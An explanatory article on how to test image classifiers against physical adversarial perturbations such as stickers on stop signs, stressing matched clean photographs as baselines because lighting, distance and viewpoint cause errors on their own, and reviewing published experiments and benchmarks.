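# Testing image classifiers against physical perturbations when lighting, distance and viewpoint also vary

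## Why does a misclassified photograph not show that the perturbation caused the error?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that computes a score for every label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest score. For a photograph of a stop sign, a road-sign classifier might compute 0.86 for "stop", 0.05 for "yield" and small scores for the rest. Most classifiers have no label for "too dark to tell", so they still assign a label to a blurred or badly lit sign, and that label is sometimes wrong.

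People can also cause classifier errors deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with a very small alteration. Much of the early work altered image files, where the attacker can set every pixel. A physical perturbation is a change to a real object, or to the light falling on it, made to cause a wrong prediction. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published kinds into patches stuck on the object, camouflage textures that cover its surface, and projected or laser light.

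Someone who sticks a patch on a sign can't control individual pixels, because the pattern has to survive the printer, the light, the lens and the sensor before it reaches the classifier. Many patterns don't. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested this with Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The classifier was given altered images first as files and then as phone photographs of copies made on an office printer. With one of the finer perturbations, it was right on 9.8% of the files but 75.8% of the photographs. A coarser perturbation had almost the same effect after printing: the classifier was right on 36.3% of the files and 36.4% of the photographs.

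### From the sign to the label

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports using a few black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier output "Speed Limit 45". With a sign like this, something can go wrong at several points between the physical sign and the classifier's label.

Printing alters the computed pattern first, because the printer cannot reproduce every colour in it. Shade, glare or a yellowish lamp then changes the colours and contrast of both the sign and the stickers. Distance and angle determine how large the sign appears in the image. At 40 feet the sign is one-eighth as wide in the image as at 5 feet, so it covers one sixty-fourth as many pixels, and a sticker that was 40 pixels across is now 5. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign appears about half as wide as it does from the front.

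The lens may be out of focus, and the sensor adds random noise to every exposure. The camera's image signal processor, the hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into a viewable picture, then corrects colours and smooths out noise, and the camera usually compresses the result. Processing and compression can change whether the classifier is right, as Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, using ordinary pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks that nobody had tampered with. When they converted the same raw photographs with two different programs, standing in for two image processors, the classifier got about 14% of the images right in one version and wrong in the other. Saving photographs at three JPEG quality settings changed overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, yet 7.6% of the images switched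 between right and wrong.

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) point out in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that camera processing can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it, or introduce one. They built patterns that fooled a classifier 92% of the time when the images passed through one particular image processor, but did not fool the same classifier when the images passed through others.

Finally, a person or program crops the sign out of the picture and resizes it to the network's input size, and the network computes its scores. A loose crop can cause an error, and the network will also misclassify some clear pictures.

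All of these stages except the printing also affect a sign with no stickers, so they could cause an error on their own. The capture conditions are the lighting, distance, viewpoint and camera settings when the photograph is taken. A condition cell is one fixed combination of them, such as 10 feet, 15 degrees and indoor light. An engineer who wants to know whether a car can recognise signs at dusk will study capture conditions for their own sake. For someone who wants to know what the stickers did, they are nuisance factors, because they change the outcome and their effect gets mixed up with the effect under study. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately left light, angle and distance loosely controlled to introduce "nuisance variability" that might destroy the perturbation.

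Vassilev and colleagues define failures caused by an attack separately from ordinary inaccuracy, which they exclude from their report. But a wrong label on a photograph doesn't show whether the perturbation caused the error or the classifier would have made it anyway.

### Four outcomes of a matched pair

Testing whether the perturbation caused the error requires a second photograph. A matched pair consists of two photographs from the same condition cell, one of the object with the perturbation and one of the same object without it (the clean object). The classifier can label each photograph correctly or incorrectly, so a pair has four possible outcomes.

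| Outcome | Clean object | Perturbed object | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | The perturbation failed in this cell |
| Only the perturbed one wrong | right | wrong | The perturbation caused the error |
| Only the clean one wrong | wrong | right | The perturbation helped, or the result is noise |
| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | The conditions were enough to cause an error |

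Suppose that someone photographs only the perturbed sign, 100 times, and the classifier mislabels 60 of the pictures. The raw success rate, meaning the share of photographs of the perturbed object that the classifier gets wrong, is 60%. Those 60 pictures combine two rows of the table, "only the perturbed one wrong" and "both wrong", and without clean photographs there is no way to tell how many belong in each. The classifier might have got all 60 right without the stickers, or all 60 wrong. Another thousand pictures of the perturbed sign would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the split.

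The case in the third row does occur. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) tested an object detector on a vase placed very near the camera under an LED bulb. The detector missed the bare vase in all 500 frames, but found it in all 500 after they put up a patch designed to hide it.

A single pair is still weak evidence, because no two photographs match perfectly. Cidon and colleagues fixed a phone in place and took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart without touching anything. The classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". If the bottle had had a sticker on it only in the picture labelled "bubble", the pair would have seemed to show clearly that the sticker worked. The "both wrong" row can instead hide a real effect. The conditions were enough to cause an error without the perturbation, but the perturbation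 might also have been enough by itself, and the pair doesn't show whether it was.

### Which wrong label, and from what kind of model

Sometimes the label itself gives a clue. A targeted perturbation has to produce one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted one succeeds with any wrong label. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern was meant to make a classifier output "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints the classifier output "rifle" 82 times, some other wrong label 16 times and a turtle label twice. The targeted success rate is therefore 82% and the untargeted rate 98%, from the same pictures. (An unpatterned print got the right label every time, so here the conditions can't take much of the credit.)

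Bad conditions often make a classifier output a wrong label, but rarely the specific label an attacker has chosen. Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 images with no adversarial perturbation and put each through 1,000 random simulated changes of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. The classifier was right 70.0% of the time on average, so an untargeted test, which counts any wrong label, would have recorded the other 30% as successful attacks. The classifier output the target label, which the researchers had picked at random, only 0.01% of the time.

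Counting only misclassifications as the attacker's chosen target makes it less likely that an error caused by lighting, distance or viewpoint is blamed on the perturbation. This protection depends on having many labels and a target unlike the true object, so it will be weaker for a road-sign classifier with 17 labels, several of them for similar-looking signs. Targeted counting also misses some harmful errors. For example, a sticker that makes the classifier label a stop sign "yield" is not counted if the target was "Speed Limit 45".

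The vase experiment used an object detector, as did several of the other well-controlled studies in this field. A classifier labels an image, while a detector also has to find the objects in a scene, and it gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. A detector can therefore fail by reporting nothing, which a classifier can't. Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to fool because the attacker has to change the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes. The reasoning about matched pairs applies to both kinds of model if missed objects are counted as errors, but success rates measured on one kind don't carry over to the other.

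### Two opposite mistakes

Without photographs of clean prints, a tester can easily blame the perturbation for errors that the conditions caused, and so overstate the threat. In Kurakin and colleagues' printout experiment, the classifier got 24.2% of the photographs wrong when the prints had the finer perturbation and 23.2% wrong when the prints were clean. With about a hundred images in each group, that is a difference of roughly one image.

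The reverse mistake is to test under conditions that weaken the perturbation, see no effect and conclude that it has none under any conditions. One set of results from Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, illustrates how both mistakes can arise. They printed 100 clean stop signs on A4 paper, along with versions perturbed by three methods, photographed them from two distances and ran the YOLO detector on the pictures.

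| Share of printed signs that the detector found | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Perturbed, fast sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Perturbed, iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| Perturbed, L-BFGS method | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, the detector missed around 70% of the perturbed signs and 72% of the clean ones, so the misses on perturbed signs don't show that the perturbation caused them. A comparison at that distance alone would find no effect, but at half a metre the iterative perturbation cut detection by more than half.

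Lu and colleagues measured both distances and concluded that physical attacks on a detector are ineffective, probably because the distance to the camera keeps changing. Of the iterative perturbations that had worked as image files, 32% stopped working when printed and photographed at the near distance and 86% at the far one, which partly supports this conclusion because the perturbations did weaken with distance. But the baseline also changed. At the far distance, the detector already missed nearly three-quarters of the clean signs, so a perturbation had few correct detections left to disrupt.

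Perturbations can still cause errors at 1.5 metres. In a smaller test by Lu and colleagues, with 30 signs and a traffic-sign classifier, the fast sign perturbation cut correct labels from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The relative drop was much larger at the greater distance. They attribute this to the coarser patterns produced by attacking the classifier, which a camera can still resolve at a distance.

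So a null result applies only to the perturbation and conditions tested, and a different perturbation may be built for other conditions. Findings like these suggested that real systems might not be at risk. Athalye and colleagues responded with a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises a single perturbation over many simulated views so that it keeps working when the view changes. They used this method to make the turtle.

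Tests have been slower than attacks to cover a range of conditions. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies still report results for a small number of sampled conditions, such as a few separate viewpoints or distances. A sample this small can make a perturbation look more or less effective than it is, depending on which conditions the experimenter picked.

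## How often do lighting, distance and viewpoint cause errors on their own?

Developers usually summarise a classifier with one number, its accuracy on a test set, which is a fixed set of pictures kept out of training. Most of those pictures show objects such as school buses upright, in decent light and from a sensible distance. A physical test also covers dusk, a distance of 40 feet and steep angles, where the same classifier may get a clean object wrong much more often. Its clean error rate for a condition cell is the share of clean photographs in that cell that it gets wrong.

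### How each factor changes the image

Distance is the easiest of the three to calculate. For an object that faces the camera:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels describes how much the lens and sensor together magnify the scene. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.76 metres wide spans about 500 pixels at 5 feet and 62 at 40 feet. A 10-centimetre sticker on the sign shrinks from 66 pixels to 8.

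At 40 feet, each pixel covers about 12 millimetres of the sign. A camera needs at least one pixel for each dark or light stripe, so stripes much narrower than 12 millimetres merge into their average colour. At 5 feet, the limit is about 1.5 millimetres. Many classifiers also take images of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and this sign is 224 pixels wide at about 11 feet. At shorter distances, the software shrinks a tight crop of the sign to fit and loses much of the extra detail. At longer distances, it enlarges the crop, which adds no detail.

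When the camera moves to the side, a flat sign keeps its height but its width shrinks with the cosine of the angle. It keeps 97% of its width at 15 degrees, 87% at 30, half at 60 and about a quarter at 75. Turning from 60 to 75 degrees therefore narrows the sign much more than turning from 0 to 15. Turning a solid object also hides some parts behind others (self-occlusion) and exposes new ones. The back of a bus, for example, has different features from the front. The angle also affects glare, because a glossy surface can reflect a lamp into the lens and create a highlight that hides whatever is printed there. A laminated sticker on a matt sign can produce a highlight that the bare sign wouldn't.

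Lighting is harder to reduce to a formula, partly because the camera adjusts to it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe three settings that control a picture's brightness. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (the lens opening) also lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but adds noise. Automatic exposure adjusts some or all of these settings, so in dim light the classifier often receives a blurred or noisy picture rather than a dark one. Lamps also differ in colour, and a lamp to one side casts shadows that can look like edges.

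Automatic exposure depends on the brightness of the whole frame or a large part of it, so an unchanged sign comes out dark against a bright sky. In a matched pair, adding a large white patch to a dark object may make the camera lower the exposure of the entire picture, so that the two photographs differ in more than the patch.

Lighting, distance and viewpoint affect the perturbation as well as the object. At 40 feet the image shows less detail of the sign, but it also contains only 8 pixels of sticker. Noise, blur and glare can hide the sticker as well as the lettering. The raw success rate can therefore stay level while the causes of the errors change. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a clean sign 5% of the time at 5 feet and 45% of the time at 40 feet, and mislabels the sign with a sticker 50% of the time at both distances. The sticker adds 45 percentage points of error at 5 feet but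 only 5 at 40 feet. Someone who photographed only the stickered sign would miss this difference and conclude that distance had no effect on the attack.

### Rendered objects in unusual poses

Some of the first large measurements on clean objects used computer graphics, which made it easy to try thousands of positions. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views. The Inception-v3 classifier labelled 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet pictures, so rendering the objects did not in itself make them harder to classify.

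They then placed each object at random angles and positions in front of the camera, under bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, the classifier was right 3.09% of the time.

The 97% figure shows that an accuracy of 77% or 83% on ordinary views guarantees little about other views. It is not an estimate of how often a road-sign classifier fails, because it covers every possible orientation, including upside down, and a car driving towards a stop sign will never see most of these poses. Many of the positions were also far from the camera, and correct labels were concentrated at the nearer positions.

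Lighting seemed to matter less in this experiment. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the three lightings, and the median across objects was 2.29 percentage points. But accuracy was only about 3%, so it had almost no room to fall, and 2.29 points is a large change relative to 3%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much lighting matters for an object in a normal pose.

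A further test is closer to what happens in a matched pair. For each object, the researchers started from 100 poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one parameter at a time, keeping the smallest change that caused an error. The typical smallest changes were:

- a turn of about 10 degrees to the side, or 8 degrees up or down
- a shift of 2 pixels across the image, or 4.5 pixels up or down it
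- a change of 5.4% in the area that the object covers

A 5.4% change in area corresponds to a change in distance of under 3%, or about a foot at 40 feet. A tester who moves the tripod slightly while putting up the sticker could therefore change the label by accident. Ordinary views can probably tolerate larger changes, because the starting poses came from a random search in which nearly every pose failed, and many must have been close to failing already.

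The wrong labels also varied widely, and the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. In Athalye and colleagues' tests of targeted perturbations, random changes almost never produced the target label, but someone who can choose the pose can produce it much more often. Alcorn and colleagues took the 50 most common wrong labels for each object and used an optimiser to look for poses that would produce each one. For the median pair of object and label, the optimiser succeeded in 92% of attempts, with nothing stuck on the object. Counting only the target label therefore protects a test from coincidences only if the tester fixes both the target and the conditions before seeing any results.

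Poses that caused errors in one network usually caused errors in others. Of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence, the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 also got more than 99% wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector, got 75.5% wrong on the 13 objects that its labels covered.

### Errors on familiar views

The classifier may have failed on the upside-down fire truck only because it had never seen one. If so, it would cope if its training pictures covered the whole range of conditions. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera position, camera angle, field of view and lights at random from fixed ranges. They trained several networks on these pictures and tested them on new ones from the same ranges, so no test condition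 was unusual.

After training on the full range of conditions, a ResNet, a common type of image network, classified 75% of the new pictures correctly. A vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles, reached 58%. Even the best network, which was designed to tolerate small shifts of the image, reached only 82%. The objects had no surface colours or textures, which makes the task harder than classifying real photographs.

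The researchers also looked for a clear pattern in the errors and found none. People find upside-down objects and odd viewpoints harder, but these networks made mistakes across the whole range. Testers therefore can't assume that some conditions, such as frontal views in good light, have a clean error rate close to zero.

Next they took pictures that a network had labelled correctly and searched for a nearby camera position or lighting arrangement that would make the network fail.

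| Network | Error found by moving the camera | Average change | Error found by changing the lights | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| Shift-tolerant network (anti-aliased) | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

Each change is measured as a share of that setting's full range. The percentages come from deliberately searching for errors, so they are not error rates for ordinary photographs. Combined with ResNet18's ordinary accuracy, they suggest that out of 100 new pictures, the model would get about 25 wrong. It would get about another 53 right, but a very small change in lighting, distance or viewpoint would be enough to cause an error.

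Writers sometimes confuse average error rates with the results of worst-case searches. An average error rate measures how often a classifier fails under typical conditions in a range, while a worst-case search looks for conditions that make it fail. A controlled test of a perturbation needs the average for each cell as its baseline, but worst-case results indicate how much two photographs from the same cell can differ when the tripod moves a few centimetres.

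Later work searched for bad viewpoints more systematically. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, point out that datasets of odd camera angles don't measure how a model does at its worst angle. For each object, their method trains a neural radiance field, a network that learns the object's 3D appearance from photographs and can draw it from new angles. The method then searches those angles for views that a classifier gets wrong. When they plotted a ResNet-50's errors against the camera's horizontal and vertical angle, they found several separate regions where it did badly. A test at three or four angles could miss all of these regions or land in one by chance.

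Ruan and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 such views into a benchmark called ImageNet-V+. They found that vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, also did poorly on these views, though they handle some other unusual pictures well. Bad viewpoints also tended to carry over between objects of the same class. This fits an earlier result from Alcorn and colleagues, in which 83% of sampled poses caused the classifier to err on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. Replacing one stop sign with another in a test therefore probably won't remove errors caused by a bad angle.

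### Real photographs under controlled light

All of that evidence relies on rendering. Since 2024, several groups have used real cameras to measure the effects of light and camera settings. In the first of these benchmarks, ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues showed ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on and then off. The camera and screen didn't move, so distance and viewpoint stayed the same. For each of the 1,000 test pictures and each state of the lamps, they took five photographs on automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings.

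The manual setting with the slowest shutter, widest aperture and highest ISO gives more than 160,000 times the exposure of the opposite extreme, so some pictures are nearly black and others nearly white. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of the pictures correctly at the camera settings where it did best and 4.5% at those where it did worst.

ResNet-50 labelled 86% of the original files correctly but only about 32% of the automatically exposed photographs. Photographing a screen lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but most of the loss came from the exposure, because the classifier got 80% right with the best single manual setting. Cameras choose exposures that look good to people, and Baek and colleagues found that these often don't suit a classifier. Some of the best pictures for the network were so pale that a person would struggle to make them out.

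Across four models, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure. With the camera fixed at one manual setting, the same switch changed accuracy by as much as 18.2 points. Locking the camera's settings makes photographs easier to compare, but it also exposes the classifier to the full effect of any change in light.

A screen gives off its own light, so lamps in the room affect it less than they would affect a road sign. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second version, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with printed pictures and six lighting arrangements. They ran 12 model configurations on both benchmarks. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) added CLIP, a vision-language model that labels a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions.

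| Share of pictures labelled correctly | Original files | Screen, automatic exposure | Prints, automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 with extra training | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 21.8% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (vision-language) | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g (large transformer) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |
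| Average of the 12 configurations | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (vision-language) | 87.6% | 49.0% | 37.7% |

The large pretrained transformers do best, the reverse of the ranking Madan and colleagues found with rendered objects. Size and training data have helped, but even the strongest model in the table misclassifies more than a third of the clean prints, with no attack applied.

The two ResNet-50 rows are the most useful for a tester. The networks have the same design, and their accuracies on the original files differ by one point. On photographs of the screen, the one trained further, with more pictures and artificially distorted copies, is 21 points more accurate. A tester who knew only the test-set accuracies would not have expected this gap.

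Software can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, so altering the brightness and colour of existing files may be a poor way to estimate the effect of bad light. In a related test, Im and colleagues added digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to methods that adapt CLIP to each new picture, and accuracy on automatically exposed photographs mostly fell. Taking several real photographs of the same scene at different camera settings and combining the model's predictions by vote worked far better, with 67.3% accuracy on the prints.

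### How much depends on the set-up

A good part of those percentages depends on how the experimenters made and photographed the prints, rather than on how classifiers respond to light. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) showed this with a re-test in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*.

Yuan and colleagues reprinted 20 pictures from ImageNet-ES Diverse and photographed them from 21 centimetres away at five light levels. They printed the pictures at two sizes, mostly about 2 or 13 centimetres wide, and photographed each size with and without zoom. They then ran the same 12 model configurations on their own photographs and the released ones.

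| Set-up, same 20 pictures | Typical width of the cropped picture | Correct under automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse as released | 280 pixels | 28.4% |
| Small print | 310 pixels | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 pixels | 60.9% |
| Large print | 1,900 pixels | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,200 pixels | 87.6% |

Zooming in raises the focal length in the formula above, so it enlarges the object in the frame as moving closer would. This gained 7 points for the small prints. It gained just over 1 for the large prints, which makes sense if the software shrinks the crop to a few hundred pixels anyway. Using a larger print gained around 30 points, but that gain may not come only from the picture filling more of the frame, because the printer could also reproduce more of its detail.

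Size doesn't explain the 25-point accuracy gap between the first two rows, because their crops are about equally wide. Yuan and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the quality of the prints, the lamps and the camera. Another possible cause is that the original camera set its exposure for a large white page, which left the small picture in the middle too dark. They couldn't test these separately because the uncropped originals aren't public.

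The set-up also changed the outcome of a comparison. Baek, Han and colleagues built ImageNet-ES Diverse to evaluate Lens, a method that chooses the camera settings at which the classifier is most confident. Lens beat automatic exposure by about 21 points on the released photographs of these 20 pictures, but did slightly worse than it in all four new set-ups. Lens isn't a perturbation, but a perturbation's effect could also be this large when measured against a poor baseline and disappear against a better one.

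With only 20 pictures, each one is worth 5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but a difference as large as 28% versus 88% is meaningful.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale replicas of a dog, two cars and a frog in dim reflected light, in front light and in back light. Under automatic exposure, the models' average accuracy was 62.5%, even though any of 118 dog labels counted as correct for the dog. OpenCLIP-h's accuracy was equivalent to classifying 11 of the 12 combinations of object and light correctly, and SwinV2-B's to classifying 5 correctly. In nearly every combination, at least one of the 288 manual settings gave the right label. This suggests that the exposure, not the object, often caused the errors, although with 288 attempts a classifier will sometimes be right by luck.

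None of these photographic tests varied the viewpoint, so they can't show whether dim light causes more errors at a steep angle than from the front. They also used older models, including DINOv2 from 2023 and the original CLIP from 2021. None of them included the large multimodal models released in 2025 and 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Why test-set accuracy is not a baseline

A published accuracy can be a poor substitute for clean photographs as the baseline. ResNet-50 got 14% of the original files wrong, but 68% of the clean screen photographs taken under automatic exposure. If a stickered object then produced 70% errors under automatic exposure, the sticker would seem to have added 56 percentage points against the 14% baseline, but only 2 against the 68% baseline.

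Taking the clean error rate from a benchmark with similar lighting isn't much safer, since the same 20 pictures gave average error rates from 12% to 72% in different set-ups. An average over all the conditions in one's own test doesn't work either. If half the cells have a clean error rate of 5% and the other half 65%, the average is 35%, which is wrong for every cell. Using it as the baseline would hide a real effect in the easy cells and suggest one in the hard cells where there might be none.

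The clean error rate therefore has to come from photographs of the clean object under each combination of lighting, distance and viewpoint, with the same camera, cropping method and classifier version. Under some combinations, as with the bare vase close to the camera, the clean error rate will be so high that the perturbation can cause almost no additional errors.

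## What does photographing the unaltered object under the same conditions show?

A clean photograph shows whether the classifier could recognise the object under the test conditions. How much it shows about the perturbation depends on which clean photograph the tester uses for comparison and how often the classifier misclassifies the clean object by chance.

### Clean and altered prints on one page

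In their printout experiment, Kurakin and colleagues put clean and altered versions of the same pictures on one sheet of paper and photographed the whole sheet with a phone. Both versions therefore shared nearly the same light, focus and exposure. Software then located square codes in the corners of the sheet, straightened the photograph and cut out each picture. (If it couldn't find all four codes, the researchers discarded the photograph, which cost them at most 10% of the images in any experiment.)

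They wanted to know whether an alteration that works in an image file still works after printing and photographing. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of working alterations that stop working on the way:

destruction rate = altered pictures that the classifier gets right once photographed ÷ altered pictures that it got wrong as files

Both counts in the destruction rate include only pictures whose clean digital file the classifier labelled correctly. The formula doesn't use the photograph of the clean print. As a result, any wrong label on a photographed altered print counts as an alteration that survived, even if the camera caused the error. If every photograph had come out black, for example, the classifier would have mislabelled nearly all of them, and the destruction rate would have been close to zero.

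Kurakin and colleagues reported the classifier's accuracy on photographs of the clean prints separately, so readers can make the comparison themselves. The clearest figures come from a set of pictures whose clean files the classifier labelled correctly and whose altered files it confidently mislabelled. Any error on a clean print in this set must have come from printing, photographing or cropping.

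| Method, and largest change to any pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Destruction rate | Altered prints labelled wrongly | Clean prints labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 18.2% |
| Fast, 2 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 11.1% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Least likely class, 2 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 7.8% |

The fast method alters the picture in one step, while the other two take many small steps and produce finer patterns. Judging by the destruction rate in the bottom row, about 7% of the alterations survived. But the classifier also got about 8% of the clean prints wrong, so possibly none survived.

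These totals don't show which pictures failed in both versions, but they do limit the possible error rate among pictures that the classifier got right as clean prints. That rate is between 94% and 100% for the alteration in the top row, and between 0% and 7.5% for the one in the bottom row. The choice of clean image therefore hardly affects the strong result in the top row but completely determines the weak result in the bottom row.

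A high destruction rate is easier to interpret than a low one because it means that the classifier recognised the altered pictures. Kurakin and colleagues also applied blur, noise and JPEG compression to image files. These undid up to 80–90% of the alterations made by iterative methods, which shows that those alterations are fragile. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 20% of the alterations made by any method. This low rate could mean that the alterations survive such changes, or that the classifier sometimes fails on darkened pictures even when they are unaltered.

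### The stop sign at fifteen positions

Eykholt and colleagues used a photograph of the clean object, rather than its image file, as the reference. They wrote that no standard method existed for evaluating physical perturbations, and proposed a two-stage method that uses photographs from fixed positions, then video from a moving car.

Eykholt's group tested two road-sign classifiers of its own. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 common US signs and was right on 91% of its test set. GTSRB-CNN was right on 95.7% of its test set. It was trained on German signs, except that the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to photograph. The results don't show whether the same stickers would fool an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) examines that question, and Eykholt's group shared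 its data for that paper.

For the stationary stage, they kept the camera at about the same height and photographed each sign once from each of 15 positions:

- 5 feet away, at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees
- 10 feet away, at 0, 15 and 30 degrees
- 15 and 20 feet away, at 0 and 15 degrees
- 25, 30 and 40 feet away, from straight ahead only

The steep angles occur only at close range. This is realistic for a roadside sign, because a driver on a straight road sees it from the side mainly when the car is nearly level with it. But the photographs don't show what happens at 60 degrees from 40 feet, and the effects of angle and distance are hard to tell apart.

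They then calculated the success rate with this formula, given here in slightly simplified notation:

success rate = Σ 1{f(A(c)) = t and f(c) = y} ÷ Σ 1{f(c) = y}

Here c is the photograph of the clean sign at one distance and angle, A(c) is the photograph of the perturbed sign at the same distance and angle, and f gives the classifier's label. The true label is y and the attacker's target is t. The term 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums over all positions.

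The formula gives a conditional success rate, which is the share of positions where the classifier outputs the target label t for the perturbed sign, counting only positions where it recognises the clean sign. For an untargeted perturbation, any label other than y counts as a success.

Suppose the classifier recognises the clean sign at 12 of the 15 positions and outputs the target for the perturbed sign at 9 of those 12. The success rate is then 75%. The other three positions don't count, even if the classifier output the target there too.

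For the drive-by stage, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it along a straight road at up to 20 miles an hour. They did this with both the clean and the perturbed sign, then cropped the sign from every tenth frame and applied a similar formula. Taking every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

### What the classifiers output

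The researchers tested several perturbations on the stop sign. One was a full-size poster of the sign with faint changes across its surface. The others were stickers on a real sign, shaped like either the words "LOVE" and "HATE" (the graffiti version) or black and white blocks of abstract art. They also altered a Right Turn sign and put stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug, which they tested with Inception-v3.

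| Object and perturbation | Classifier | Target label | Positions with the target label | Positions with any wrong label | Drive-by frames with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 11 of 15 | not reported |
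| Right Turn sign, poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 15 of 15 | not reported |
| Stop sign, art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Microwave, sticker | Inception-v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 | not reported |
| Coffee mug, sticker | Inception-v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | not reported |

LISA-CNN recognised the clean signs in every test, including every sampled frame of the drive-by videos. The rule about clean photographs therefore never excluded a pair in these tests, so the conditional success rate equals the raw success rate. Eykholt and colleagues report that GTSRB-CNN recognised 99.4% of their own 181 stop-sign pictures.

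The clean photographs also show that the graffiti stickers probably had a large effect at the four positions where they failed, though not quite large enough to change the label. According to an earlier version of the paper, LISA-CNN's average confidence in "stop" for the clean sign was 96.8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. For the graffiti sign at those four positions, it was only 34% to 40%. Without the clean photographs, someone might have taken 40% as normal for a sign at that distance.

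Three of those four positions were 5 feet from the sign. The classifier output the target label at only one of the five positions at 5 feet, but at nine of the ten positions further away. The same stickers would have given a figure below 66.67% in a test with more positions at 5 feet, and a higher one in a test with fewer.

### Does the rule ensure that the perturbation caused the error?

Eykholt and colleagues write that requiring the classifier to label the photograph of the unaltered object correctly "ensures that the misclassification is caused by the added perturbation instead of other factors". This is true for only some of the errors classifiers make on unaltered objects.

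Suppose glare hides the lettering at one position, so the classifier always mislabels the sign there, with or without stickers. Because the classifier mislabels the photograph without stickers, the rule excludes that pair of photographs, and the error is not attributed to the stickers.

Suppose instead that the classifier misclassifies the clean sign at random in 20% of photographs at every position, because of sensor noise or tiny shifts in focus and exposure, and that the stickers have no effect. A tester takes 100 matched pairs, and the classifier gets the clean photograph right in about 80 of them. In those 80 pairs, it also misclassifies 20% of the perturbed photographs, or about 16. The untargeted conditional success rate is therefore 16 ÷ 80, or 20%, even though the stickers have no effect.

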